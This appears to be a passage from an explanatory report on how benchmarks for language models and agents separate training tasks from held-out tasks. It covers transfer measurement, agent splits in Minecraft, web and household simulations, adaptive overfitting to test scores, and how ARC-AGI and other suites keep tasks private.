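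### Task2Vec and measured transfer

Task2Vec, which Achille and colleagues introduced in 2019, ignores descriptions and uses a task's labelled examples. The researcher takes one pre-trained network, called the probe, and fits a new output layer to the examples. The next step is to calculate how sensitive the network's predictions are to a small change in each of its parameters:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w_i)²

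Here w_i is a parameter, and p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to output y for input x. A large F_i means the task depends heavily on w_i. After some averaging, these values form a vector for the task. Two tasks count as close if they depend on the same parts of the network, regardless of their names.

Task2Vec suits a benchmark like CrossFit, where a task is just a set of examples. But the vector it produces depends on the choice of probe, and 16 examples per class may be too few to give a stable one. Ye and colleagues suggest methods of this type for choosing training tasks but did not try them, so their results don't show whether Task2Vec would have predicted the gains better than their categories did.

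The most direct approach is to measure transfer itself. The researcher trains a model on task A, tests it on task B and compares the score with that of a model without the extra training:

transfer(A → B) = score on B after training on A − score on B without it

How much training on one task helps with another can depend on which task comes first. Learning to summarise emails might help a model spot complaints more than learning to spot complaints helps it summarise. Training on one task can also make a model worse at others. When the UnpredicTable researchers trained models on one language dataset at a time, two lowered the average test score. One was PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical knowledge, and the other was about sorting Yahoo questions by topic.

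For a pool of 160 tasks, the costs are very different:

| Measure | What it needs | Work for 160 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of descriptions | a description of each task | process 160 short texts |
| Task2Vec | labelled examples and a probe network | fit 160 output layers and calculate the sensitivities |
| Measured transfer | labelled examples and a model to train | train 160 models and run 25,440 tests |

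In CrossFit, the model would also have to be fine-tuned on the test task for each of those 25,440 tests. Ye and colleagues drew five different sets of examples for each task to reduce the role of chance, which would bring the total to 127,200 fine-tuning runs.

Even then, the results would cover only single training tasks. They might not predict what happens when a model trains on 45 tasks at once, because two tasks can teach the same thing or interfere with each other. Transfer also depends on the training method. ARC gained 6.49% with one method and lost 6.22% with another. Still, results from one method give some indication of results from another. In CrossFit's random partition, the gains from ordinary training and from MAML had a rank correlation of 0.66 across the test tasks.

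Using measured transfer to make the split creates a further problem. Suppose designers call two tasks distant when training on one does not help with the other, and then hold out the most distant tasks. Models will do badly on those tasks because the designers selected them for poor transfer. It would be safer to measure transfer with one model and test a different one, or to leave the split unchanged and publish the transfer figures next to the scores.

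### What an "unseen category" is

When designers report that a test task comes from an unseen category, they mean that no training task has the label they gave it. Holding out a category did sharply lower scores for question writing in Natural Instructions. But the CrossFit comparison shows that the category of the training tasks can change completely with no visible effect on scores, and the web tables show that training on tasks with no apparent connection to a test task can still help with it.

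A claim about how far held-out tasks are from the training tasks needs a measurement. Task descriptions are easy enough to compare in any pool, so designers could publish each held-out task's nearest training task along with its score. Readers could then check whether similar tasks, such as "sort these numbers" and "put this list in order", had been split between the training and held-out sets.

A more convincing check is to train a second model. If the shop holds out summarising, it can train one model on 20 tasks with no summarising and another on 20 tasks of which five are summarising, then test both on the same held-out summaries. A large gap between the scores would mean that summarising differs substantially from the other tasks for that model and training method. If the scores are about the same, the shop can't claim that its first model generalised far beyond its training tasks, even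 though none of them involved summarising.

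## How are splits made for agents that act in games, websites and simulated homes?

An agent's task has more parts than a language task, and any of them can be new while the others stay familiar. Suppose the shop trains an agent to issue refunds in its order system. An "unseen" test could then change any of these:

| What is new | Test for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The layout | the same system after a redesign has moved the buttons |
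| The objects | products that it has never refunded |
| The goal | cancelling an order instead of refunding it |
| The website or application | refunds in another shop's system |
| The whole environment | a puzzle game, or a robot in a kitchen |

A good score on one of these tests says little about the others, so a split has to state which parts are new.

### New scenery and new tasks in Minecraft

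In 2022, Fan and colleagues tested their MineDojo agents on new surroundings and on new tasks. For the first test, they kept the goals and changed the terrain, weather and light, using 27 scenarios that the agents had not trained in:

| Task | Success in training conditions | Success in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 55.9% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 62.1% |
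| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 39.9% |

On three of the four tasks, success fell by 15% to 33% of its original level. The milking result means little because the score varied widely between training runs (64.5 ± 37.1).

For comparison, agents that used a general-purpose image model lost between 32% and 77%. Fan and colleagues credit the difference to having trained their own image model on Minecraft videos. Those videos presumably show plenty of deserts, rain and darkness, so the "unseen" conditions may have been familiar to the image model. The comparison agents also learned by imitation, which could explain some of the gap.

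For the second test, they took an agent trained on 12 tasks and gave it two others. It first tried them without practice and then after some further training. A third agent got the same amount of practice but started from scratch:

| New task | No practice | After practice | Practice from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a pig | 1.3% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect spider string | 1.6% | 36.5% | 12.5% |

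The 12 training tasks included hunting cows, hunting sheep and fighting spiders, so both new tasks were similar to ones the agent had trained on. The agent still failed almost completely at first. Fan and colleagues say this was because it had never interacted with pigs or spider string. Its earlier training seems to have helped it learn the new tasks quickly, but a test without practice would not have shown this.

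Two tasks are enough to show that such a head start is possible, but not how common it is. The lead over starting from scratch was 46 points on one task and 24 on the spider-string task. The average was 35 points, with a 95% interval from about −105 to +175. The spider-string result is uncertain even on its own, because scores varied so much across the three training runs (36.5 ± 16.9, against 12.5 ± 12.7 from scratch).

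### New websites

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, collected 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites. The agent gets a goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, and works through saved copies of the pages. At each step it has to choose the right element on the page and the right action, such as clicking or typing. The benchmark has three tests:

- **New task.** These 252 tasks come from websites in the training set. Deng and colleagues drew them at random and say that the agent has probably trained on similar ones.
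- **New website.** These 177 tasks are on websites that are missing from training, though the agent has trained on others in the same domain, such as travel or shopping.
- **New domain.** These 912 tasks cover two whole domains, information and services, that are missing from training.

That leaves 1,009 tasks for training. The best of the fine-tuned models had these scores:

| | New task | New website | New domain |
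|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed correctly | 52.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% |
| Tasks with every step correct | 5.2% | 5.1% | 2.9% |

The step scores are more useful here because hardly any whole tasks succeeded. But they somewhat overstate the agent's ability, since it gets the correct history before each step and never has to recover from its own mistakes.

The model's score fell 13 points on new websites but no further when the domain was also new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in how websites are designed and respond, and that tasks in different domains tend to need the same operations. For the shop, this would mean that an agent trained on other shops' systems has little advantage over one trained on travel sites. However, the three tests contain different tasks, so the new-domain tasks may have been easier.

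The new-task test has a further weakness. *AdaptAgent* (2024) compared the test's tasks with the training tasks, using Jaccard similarity on single words, and found many highly similar pairs. For example, "Book a table for two in Boston" and "book a table for four in Boston" would score 0.75 because they share six of their eight distinct words.

To make a better split, the researchers pooled the two sets, compared all the tasks on each website, and put the tasks least like any other on the same site into the test set. This removes near-copies, but it also fills the test set with each site's most unusual requests, which may explain part of any drop in scores on the new version.

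Test tasks that nearly copy training tasks matter more when an agent can look up its past attempts. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Mind2Web to test agents that store their experience of the training tasks in memory and retrieve it during the test. If a test task nearly repeats a training task, such an agent may only have to find the earlier run and change a detail.

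### New rooms, familiar chores

ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the two text-based simulations, have official splits that many researchers use. Both splits hold back less than the word "unseen" suggests.

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built theirs from six types of household chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. There are 3,553 training tasks and two test sets:

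- The **seen** set has 140 tasks. The chore, the object, its destination and the room all match a training task, but the things in the room are in different places or look different.
- The **unseen** set has 134 tasks, all in rooms that are missing from training.

All six types of chore appear in training and in both test sets. For example, an agent that has heated potatoes in 20 kitchens during training may be tested on heating one in a new kitchen.

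*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) has 30 tasks on ten school science topics, each with between 10 and 1,400 variations. In one task, the agent has to find out whether an object conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a light bulb. Half of each task's variations are for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. The development and test sets include substances, animals and plants that are missing from training, but no new tasks.

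If a type of chore counts as a task, both splits test new *instances* of seen tasks. This was a reasonable challenge for the agents of the time, but it no longer seems to be one on ALFWorld. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* reports that an ordinary fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters completed 94.1% of the tasks in the unseen set, compared with 89.6% for the scripted expert that comes with the simulation.

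The unseen rooms may be little or no harder than the familiar ones. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. It scored 81.4% on tasks like those in training and 89.6% on tasks labelled out-of-distribution (unlike the training data). Another model, which had no training in the simulation, scored 62.6% and 60.7%. This comparison assumes that these are the official seen and unseen sets, which seems likely.

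There were hints of this from the start. Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of six types of chore, and in the text version of the simulation, three of the agents did better in unseen rooms than in seen ones. These scores are weak evidence, though, because each covers a few dozen tasks at most and comes from whichever of eight training runs scored best on that same test.

### Holding out whole groups of tasks

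For their stricter split, the researchers behind *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* divided ALFWorld's six types of chore and ScienceWorld's tasks into easy and hard groups, fine-tuned models only on the easy groups, and tested them on both:

| Model | ALFWorld, easy | ALFWorld, hard | ScienceWorld, easy | ScienceWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
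| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6% | 23.0% | 43.5% | 14.1% |

Every model did worse on the held-out groups, with very large drops on ALFWorld. But these groups are both new and harder, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop comes from novelty. Training a second model on hard tasks as well would have separated the effects of novelty and difficulty. Before any fine-tuning, Ministral completed 8.2% of the easy ALFWorld tasks and none of the hard ones. Training on easy tasks raised its score on hard tasks to 34.4%, which is substantial generalisation, even though the paper describes the result as a collapse.

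They also gave the agents examples during both fine-tuning and testing. A program searched a store of past runs and put the two most relevant in the prompt. Ministral's score on the hard ALFWorld chores rose to 88.5%, and the other three models scored between 73.8% and 91.8%. The gains on ScienceWorld were smaller, and Gemma's score there did not improve.

For these results, the store contained expert runs of the hard tasks. The agents had not trained on such tasks, but each was shown two demonstrations. This is a fair test for a shop that has recorded a few refunds and wants an agent to learn from them immediately, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on a task that nobody has demonstrated.

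Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, split the tasks by goal template instead. A template is a pattern such as "put a clean [object] on the [place]". Tasks in their in-distribution test follow templates from training, with new objects and layouts, while those in the out-of-distribution test follow new templates. Their agent, Multi², has one part that sets sub-goals and another that carries them out. Its scores with three underlying models were:

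| Underlying model | ScienceWorld, familiar templates | ScienceWorld, new templates | ALFWorld, familiar templates | ALFWorld, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 60.7 | 29.0 | 61.4 | 49.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0 | 31.3 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 | 30.7 | 57.9 | 56.4 |

New templates lowered scores much more on ScienceWorld than on ALFWorld. The choice of split also affected which method scored higher. With Llama on ScienceWorld, Multi² beat an earlier method called Glider by 67.6 to 60.5 on familiar templates, but Glider beat Multi² by 34.4 to 30.7 on new ones.

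### Training in one environment and testing in another

All the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld splits above keep the agent in the simulation where it trained. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, formally separate this from a test in a different environment. For **in-domain** generalisation, the researcher splits the tasks within each environment into two non-overlapping sets, as Mishra and colleagues did with language tasks. For **cross-domain** generalisation, the researcher splits the environments themselves. If I^train and I^eval are the sets of environments used for training and evaluation, then

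I^train ∩ I^eval = ∅

Whether a test is in-domain or cross-domain still depends on what counts as one environment. If every website is its own environment, Mind2Web's new-website test is cross-domain. But Liu and colleagues give shopping on Amazon and on eBay as an example of in-domain tasks, and shopping and mathematics as an example of cross-domain tasks.

One study used four environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, the simulated store WebShop, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the other three, then repeated this for each environment. It ran every experiment three times and, to reduce noise, averaged the scores of the last four saved versions of each model.

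The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so there would have been no ability to lose. Liu and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on expert runs from ScienceWorld and on its own runs from ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates in the environments that were not used for the reinforcement learning that followed:

| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld | Average change |
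|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| ALFWorld | | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | −6.7 points |
| WebShop | 17.0% | | 9.0% | 13.8% | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | | 13.0% | −3.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | | −2.2 |

All 12 scores fell, while success in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points. The agents in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* usually improved in new environments, so a loss is not inevitable, but a team that tested its agent only in the training environment would not notice one.

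ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, yet training in ALFWorld lowered the ScienceWorld score more than training in Sokoban did. Liu and colleagues found that the amount of text describing each state and the amount of planning a task needs fitted the results better than subject matter did. The text averaged about 1,600 characters per state in ALFWorld and 2,900 to 3,100 in the other environments. They estimated the amount of planning from the number of steps taken. Training in ScienceWorld and Sokoban, which were fairly high on both measures, did the least harm.

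Many other properties would fit the results from only four environments equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". They then tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions during training. In all six combinations of three training environments and two starting points, the total score in the other environments was between 6% and 43% higher than without the details. This is better evidence, because the tasks stayed the same. The details mostly reduced the losses and didn't produce new abilities. From one starting point, for example, training in ALFWorld cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.2% without the details and to 23.8% with them.

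The initial fine-tuning also affects which environments count as unseen. It covered three of the four, so only Sokoban was missing from all the earlier agent training. When Liu and colleagues skipped that fine-tuning and gave the model a little practice in WebShop instead, further training in WebShop left its Sokoban score almost unchanged, at 12.8% compared with 12.5%. After the broader fine-tuning, the same training cut the score from 14.1% to 9.0%. An agent's score in a new environment can therefore depend on training stages that aren't part of the split.

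### Tests that are neither too close nor too far

Suppose the shop trains its agent on five refunds and then tests it on the same five with different customer names. The agent can succeed by repeating what it did before, so a high score doesn't show that it learned the refund policy. If the shop tests it on Sokoban instead, knowing the policy can't help, so a score that doesn't improve wouldn't show that the agent failed to learn it.

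Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this argument in *GDPevo* by designing the training and test tasks together. The benchmark has 240 business tasks in 24 groups, covering areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks that share one environment, such as a medical-records system.

A program built from language-model agents breaks each business procedure into small rules that a model couldn't know from pre-training, because they are one company's private conventions. It spreads the rules over the training tasks and combines them differently in the test tasks. For the shop, a group might include these:

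| Task | Postage is not refundable | Gift-card purchases get store credit | A manager approves refunds over £80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training task 1 | yes | | |
| Training task 2 | yes | yes | |
| Training task 3 | | | yes |
| Test task 1 | | yes | yes |

The agent can learn both rules in the test task from its training, but it has never had to apply them together. It can't solve the task by copying an earlier answer, and if it guesses the usual policy, it will probably miss at least one rule.

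In the main experiment, an agent studied the five training tasks with their correct answers and wrote down what it had learned in a skill file. A fresh copy of the agent then tried the test tasks with that file. Nobody changed the model's parameters, so the "training" here consists entirely of notes:

| Model | Without training tasks | With training tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6% | 67.1% | 16.4 |
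| GPT-5.5 | 49.4% | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 43.6% | 48.8% | 5.2 |

A model given all the rules, the training tasks and their answers scored 91.6%. Most of the agents' remaining failures therefore seem to come from rules they did not learn or did not write down properly, and fewer from tasks that are too hard. Claude Opus 4.8 closed about 40% of the gap to that score, and DeepSeek about 11%.

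The size of the gains depends partly on how Zhou and colleagues chose the groups. They kept a group only if a trial agent scored roughly 40% to 60% without training, improved by about 10 to 30 points with it, and still finished below 80%. The trial agent ran on GPT-5.5, so the selection by itself would produce a gain close to the 15 points measured for GPT-5.5. The benchmark is better for comparing agents than for measuring how much agents in general learn from five examples, and even the comparisons may be slightly biased because the trials used only one model.

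Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the gains came from the planted rules. They took one group each from customer management, business planning and finance, and tested skill files written for one group on the other two. Files based on correct answers helped most in their own group and lowered the score in five of the six tests on other groups, by up to 5.0 points. We would expect this if the files mainly contained rules specific to one company.

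The pattern was different when the agent learned only from the scores of its own attempts, without seeing the correct answers. Practice on the customer-management tasks then raised its score on new tasks of that kind by 2.6 points, but raised its finance score by 5.9. The finance tasks had their own rules, so much of that gain probably came from more general lessons, such as how to search a database or lay out an answer.

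## How can held-out tasks stay unseen once a benchmark is in use?

The company rules in GDPevo were new to every model because Zhou and colleagues had just invented them. Once a benchmark is public, though, later models may train on its tasks and answers. Developers can also test a system, adjust it and test it again until the score rises, which makes the score misleading even if no model trains on a test task. Benchmark designers therefore keep some tasks secret, and some developers avoid looking at certain scores until they have finished a model.

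### Learning the answers from the scores

Suppose the shop has 500 test emails, half of them complaints. A developer can submit answers and see the score, but can't read the emails. The developer's program fills in 100 answer sheets at random and reverses the answers on every sheet that scores below 50%. It then gives each email the answer that most of the 100 sheets agree on. This final sheet will score about 64%, but the program would still get only 50% on new emails.

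Each score reveals a little about the correct answers, and the vote adds these clues together. With k random sheets and n emails, the expected score is roughly

Φ(0.8 · √(k/n))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula gives 54% for 10 sheets, 64% for 100 and 79% for 500.

Developers keep the prompts and settings that score well, and some of those score well only by luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 120 tasks, and each version would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. The standard error of each score is 4.6 percentage points, so if the versions' errors were independent, we would expect the best one to score about 58% or 59%. Versions of one system tend to fail on the same tasks, so the best score is inflated by less than this.

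An ordinary error bar assumes that the researcher chose the system before looking at the test. If researchers fix k systems in advance and score them on a test of n examples, the largest error among the scores grows only with √(log k / n), so they can safely compare thousands of systems on a big test. If they use earlier scores to design each new system, the error can grow much faster, with √(k/n).

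Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The reusable holdout*. In one simulation, the labels were random, so no method could truly do better than 50% accuracy. An analyst who consulted the held-out data while choosing variables still measured an accuracy above 60% on it. The paper proposes that analysts use the held-out data only through a program. If a result is about the same on the training and held-out data, the program returns only the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

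This method doesn't suit held-out tasks well. Models usually score differently on training tasks and held-out tasks, so the program would have to reveal the held-out score nearly every time. Adding enough noise to protect a set of 120 tasks would also hide most of the differences between models. A simpler precaution is to give developers feedback on one set of tasks and produce the final ranking from another.

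In practice, repeated testing may do less damage than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. They compared the scores entrants could see during each contest with the final scores on hidden data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. But many of those contests had thousands of test examples, and a benchmark with 120 tasks has much less protection against overfitting.

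### The sets in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is the best-documented attempt to keep tasks unseen over several years. It has public tasks that anyone can download, semi-private tasks for testing commercial models, and private tasks for its contests:

| Version | Public, for training | Public, for evaluation or demonstration | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
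| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | none | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Sources disagree about the public part of ARC-AGI-2. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) both give the figures in the table. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists only 400 training tasks, imported from ARC-AGI-1, and doesn't mention a public evaluation set. That set exists, since Land tested a system on it, and the 400 tasks are probably only part of the training set. All three papers list 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

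Testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to the company's own servers, so the organisers call these tasks only semi-private. For the private tasks, contestants submit their program instead. According to Favole and colleagues, the program runs offline and has 12 hours to solve all 120 tasks, on either an ordinary processor or four graphics chips.

The contests also guard against the effects of repeated testing. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about ten each. According to Chollet and colleagues, the scores shown during a contest come from the semi-private tasks, and the final ranking comes from the private ones. A team that tunes its program to the visible scores therefore gains nothing in the final ranking from lucky guesses on the semi-private tasks.

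### What similar private tasks can detect

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than any other language model had. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 tasks. The rules allow this, since the set exists for training, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and so couldn't show how much it helped. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released to the public was a different version from the one tested.

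Land's system for ARC-AGI-2 has existing models produce up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, then has other model runs compare the reasoning behind them and choose two. Both systems did slightly worse on the semi-private tasks:

| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private |
|---|---|---|
| o3, lower compute | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| o3, about 172 times the compute | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| Land's system | 76.1% | 72.9% |

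If a model had memorised the public answers, we would expect it to score much higher on the public tasks than on the held-out ones. The gaps here are small enough to be due to chance. They are 7.1 points for o3 with lower compute (standard error about 4.7) and 3.2 points for Land's system (standard error about 5.6).

Another possible explanation is that the semi-private puzzles were harder for Land's system. The system stops early when its first candidates agree, so harder puzzles would tend to cost more. It cost $38.99 per task on the semi-private set and $19.69 on the public one, though differences in prices or repeated requests could also have raised the cost.

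A small gap doesn't show that the puzzles were unfamiliar, either. If the public and private tasks are alike, practising on tasks like the public ones raises both scores. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this on a large scale. A model would invent similar puzzles and solve them, a program would check the solutions, and the developer would train the model on the successful reasoning, repeating the process for millions of puzzles. The model would then have practised on many tasks like the private ones without having seen any of them.

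Chollet and colleagues believe something like this has happened with ARC, deliberately or by accident. ARC puzzles store each colour as a number, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't mention ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". This is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much the training raised its score.

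Contestants' scores on the private tasks have also risen sharply. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24.03%, from a team that relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test. The programs can therefore solve puzzles that their developers have never seen. On the ladder in OPT-IML Bench, though, these puzzles are new tasks from a seen category.

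### Private games that differ from the public ones

ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from its public ones. The 25 public games are meant to be clear and fun. The 110 private games are much harder for both people and AI, and few of their rules appear in the public games.

The designers also wanted every game to be different, so they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. They also keep the games' informal names secret, because a name might hint at the goal, and publicly identify each game only by a four-character code, such as "ls20".

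An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs. Each game consists of levels, and the score for a level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for people who completed the level on their first try. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Thinking and internal tool use are free. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the square outside the bracket, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.)

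Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose that the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and an agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%, so its score for the game is

(1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) / 15 = 11%

Another rule stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. An agent that completes three of five levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

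Scoring agents by how many actions they take makes it more important to keep the games secret. A new player must use actions to find out what each button does, but an agent that already knows the game can go straight to the solution. To demonstrate this, the designers released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

ARC Prize's official leaderboard never includes scores from the public games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly a million submitted results for those games, and ARC Prize has also released 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing. Any model trained since then could have learned from the recordings.

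### Tuning to three games

The designers also tested what happens when people tune a system to a few games without training the model. They hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on all 25. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the score stayed at 0% on bp35. The designers conclude that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

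Their example only partly supports this. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness helped with at least one new game. The two games also differ in difficulty. In ARC Prize's human tests, 6 of 12 people solved tr87 and 2 of 14 solved bp35. The result shows that a harness can help a great deal with one game and not at all with another, but not that familiarity was the reason.

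Some other evidence that the public games are a poor guide comes from a prize-winning entrant in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, who reported that checks on those games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score (ARC Prize, 2026).

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games. By November, one had reached 100%:

| Date (2026) | System | Setup | Public games | Semi-private games |
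|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 13.3% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema harness | 99.0% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema harness | 95.4% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | adapted | | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapted | | 100% |

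The July scores near the ceiling all come from public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. They ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 with a different model or more reasoning, and kept the better score. Keeping the better score can only raise the total, so the reported result slightly overstates how well the harness performs.

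Coding agents don't need to write the rules as a program to do well on the public games. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, one agent that wasn't required to do so completed every level with GPT-5.6 Sol in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that both September scores are from the semi-private games. Faisal's article, which reports the November results, doesn't name the set. Those results are almost certainly from the semi-private games too, because ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its leaderboard and reserves the fully private games for the contest.

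The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write after each move. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these settings in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored surprisingly badly. The settings are general features of OpenAI's service and contain no advice about the games, so turning them on is a much milder form of tuning than building a harness around three games.

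The setup also greatly affects the scores of other companies' models. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted setup and 49.8% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard setup, at 81.2%.

Leaked games might explain the rise. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. We would expect this from either a very fast learner or a model that had already seen the games. ARC Prize regards the rise as real progress and quotes notes in which the model works out the rules and plans its moves. Those notes are from public games, so they can't show whether the model had already seen the semi-private ones.

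The contest provides better evidence because it uses the fully private games, which never go to an AI company's servers. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline. If an offline program can do that well on games that nobody outside had seen, much larger models could do well on the semi-private ones without a leak.

### Development suites and unseen suites

A developer can also protect a test by not looking at the results. The Tulu 3 team, whose checks for leaked test questions came up earlier, divided its benchmarks into a development suite and an unseen suite. During training, the team used only scores from the development suite to make decisions. It ran the unseen suite at the end, to find out whether the improvements held up on other tests of the same skills:

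| Skill | Development test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
| Maths | GSM-8K, MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Programming | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
| Following exact instructions | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |

IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "answer in fewer than 100 words", and IFEval-OOD does the same with new kinds of instruction. Models that did well on IFEval did far worse on IFEval-OOD. The team that wrote IFEval-OOD took this as a sign that developers had trained models to follow the particular kinds of instruction in IFEval, although the new instructions may also have been harder.

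This approach takes very little effort and doesn't require keeping the tests secret, but it protects only against the team's own tuning. Most of the unseen tests were public, so the underlying model's pre-training data could have included them. Outsiders also have to trust that nobody looked at the scores early.

An unseen suite also becomes less unseen each time a team uses it. The Allen Institute for AI held out MMLU-Pro for Tulu 3, then held it out again for its OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 base models. By then it had published scores on the test and knew what sort of model did well. For Olmo 3 it also held out BIG-Bench Hard, which had been a development test for Tulu 3. The label "held-out" only describes how a team used a test during one project, and the same team may have tuned an earlier model to it.

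### What secrecy costs

Private tasks avoid some of these problems, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues could find duplicates and impossible tasks in MineDojo only because the list was public. In ARC-AGI-3, heavy use of the public games exposed a fault in the scoring. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a player could lose points through bad luck. The baseline at the time was the second-best human result, so such bad luck could lower a score sharply. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median human result and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

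The new scoring applies to the private games too, but far fewer people have played them, so similar faults are more likely to go unnoticed. The designers test every game on about ten people and keep it only if at least two complete it, but an unfair game can still pass this test.

Researchers also learn less from a private score. Land couldn't see the records of the semi-private run, so the detailed analysis of the system's errors covers only the public tasks. The shop would have the same problem if a supplier reported that its refund agent had failed 27% of secret tests without describing any of them.

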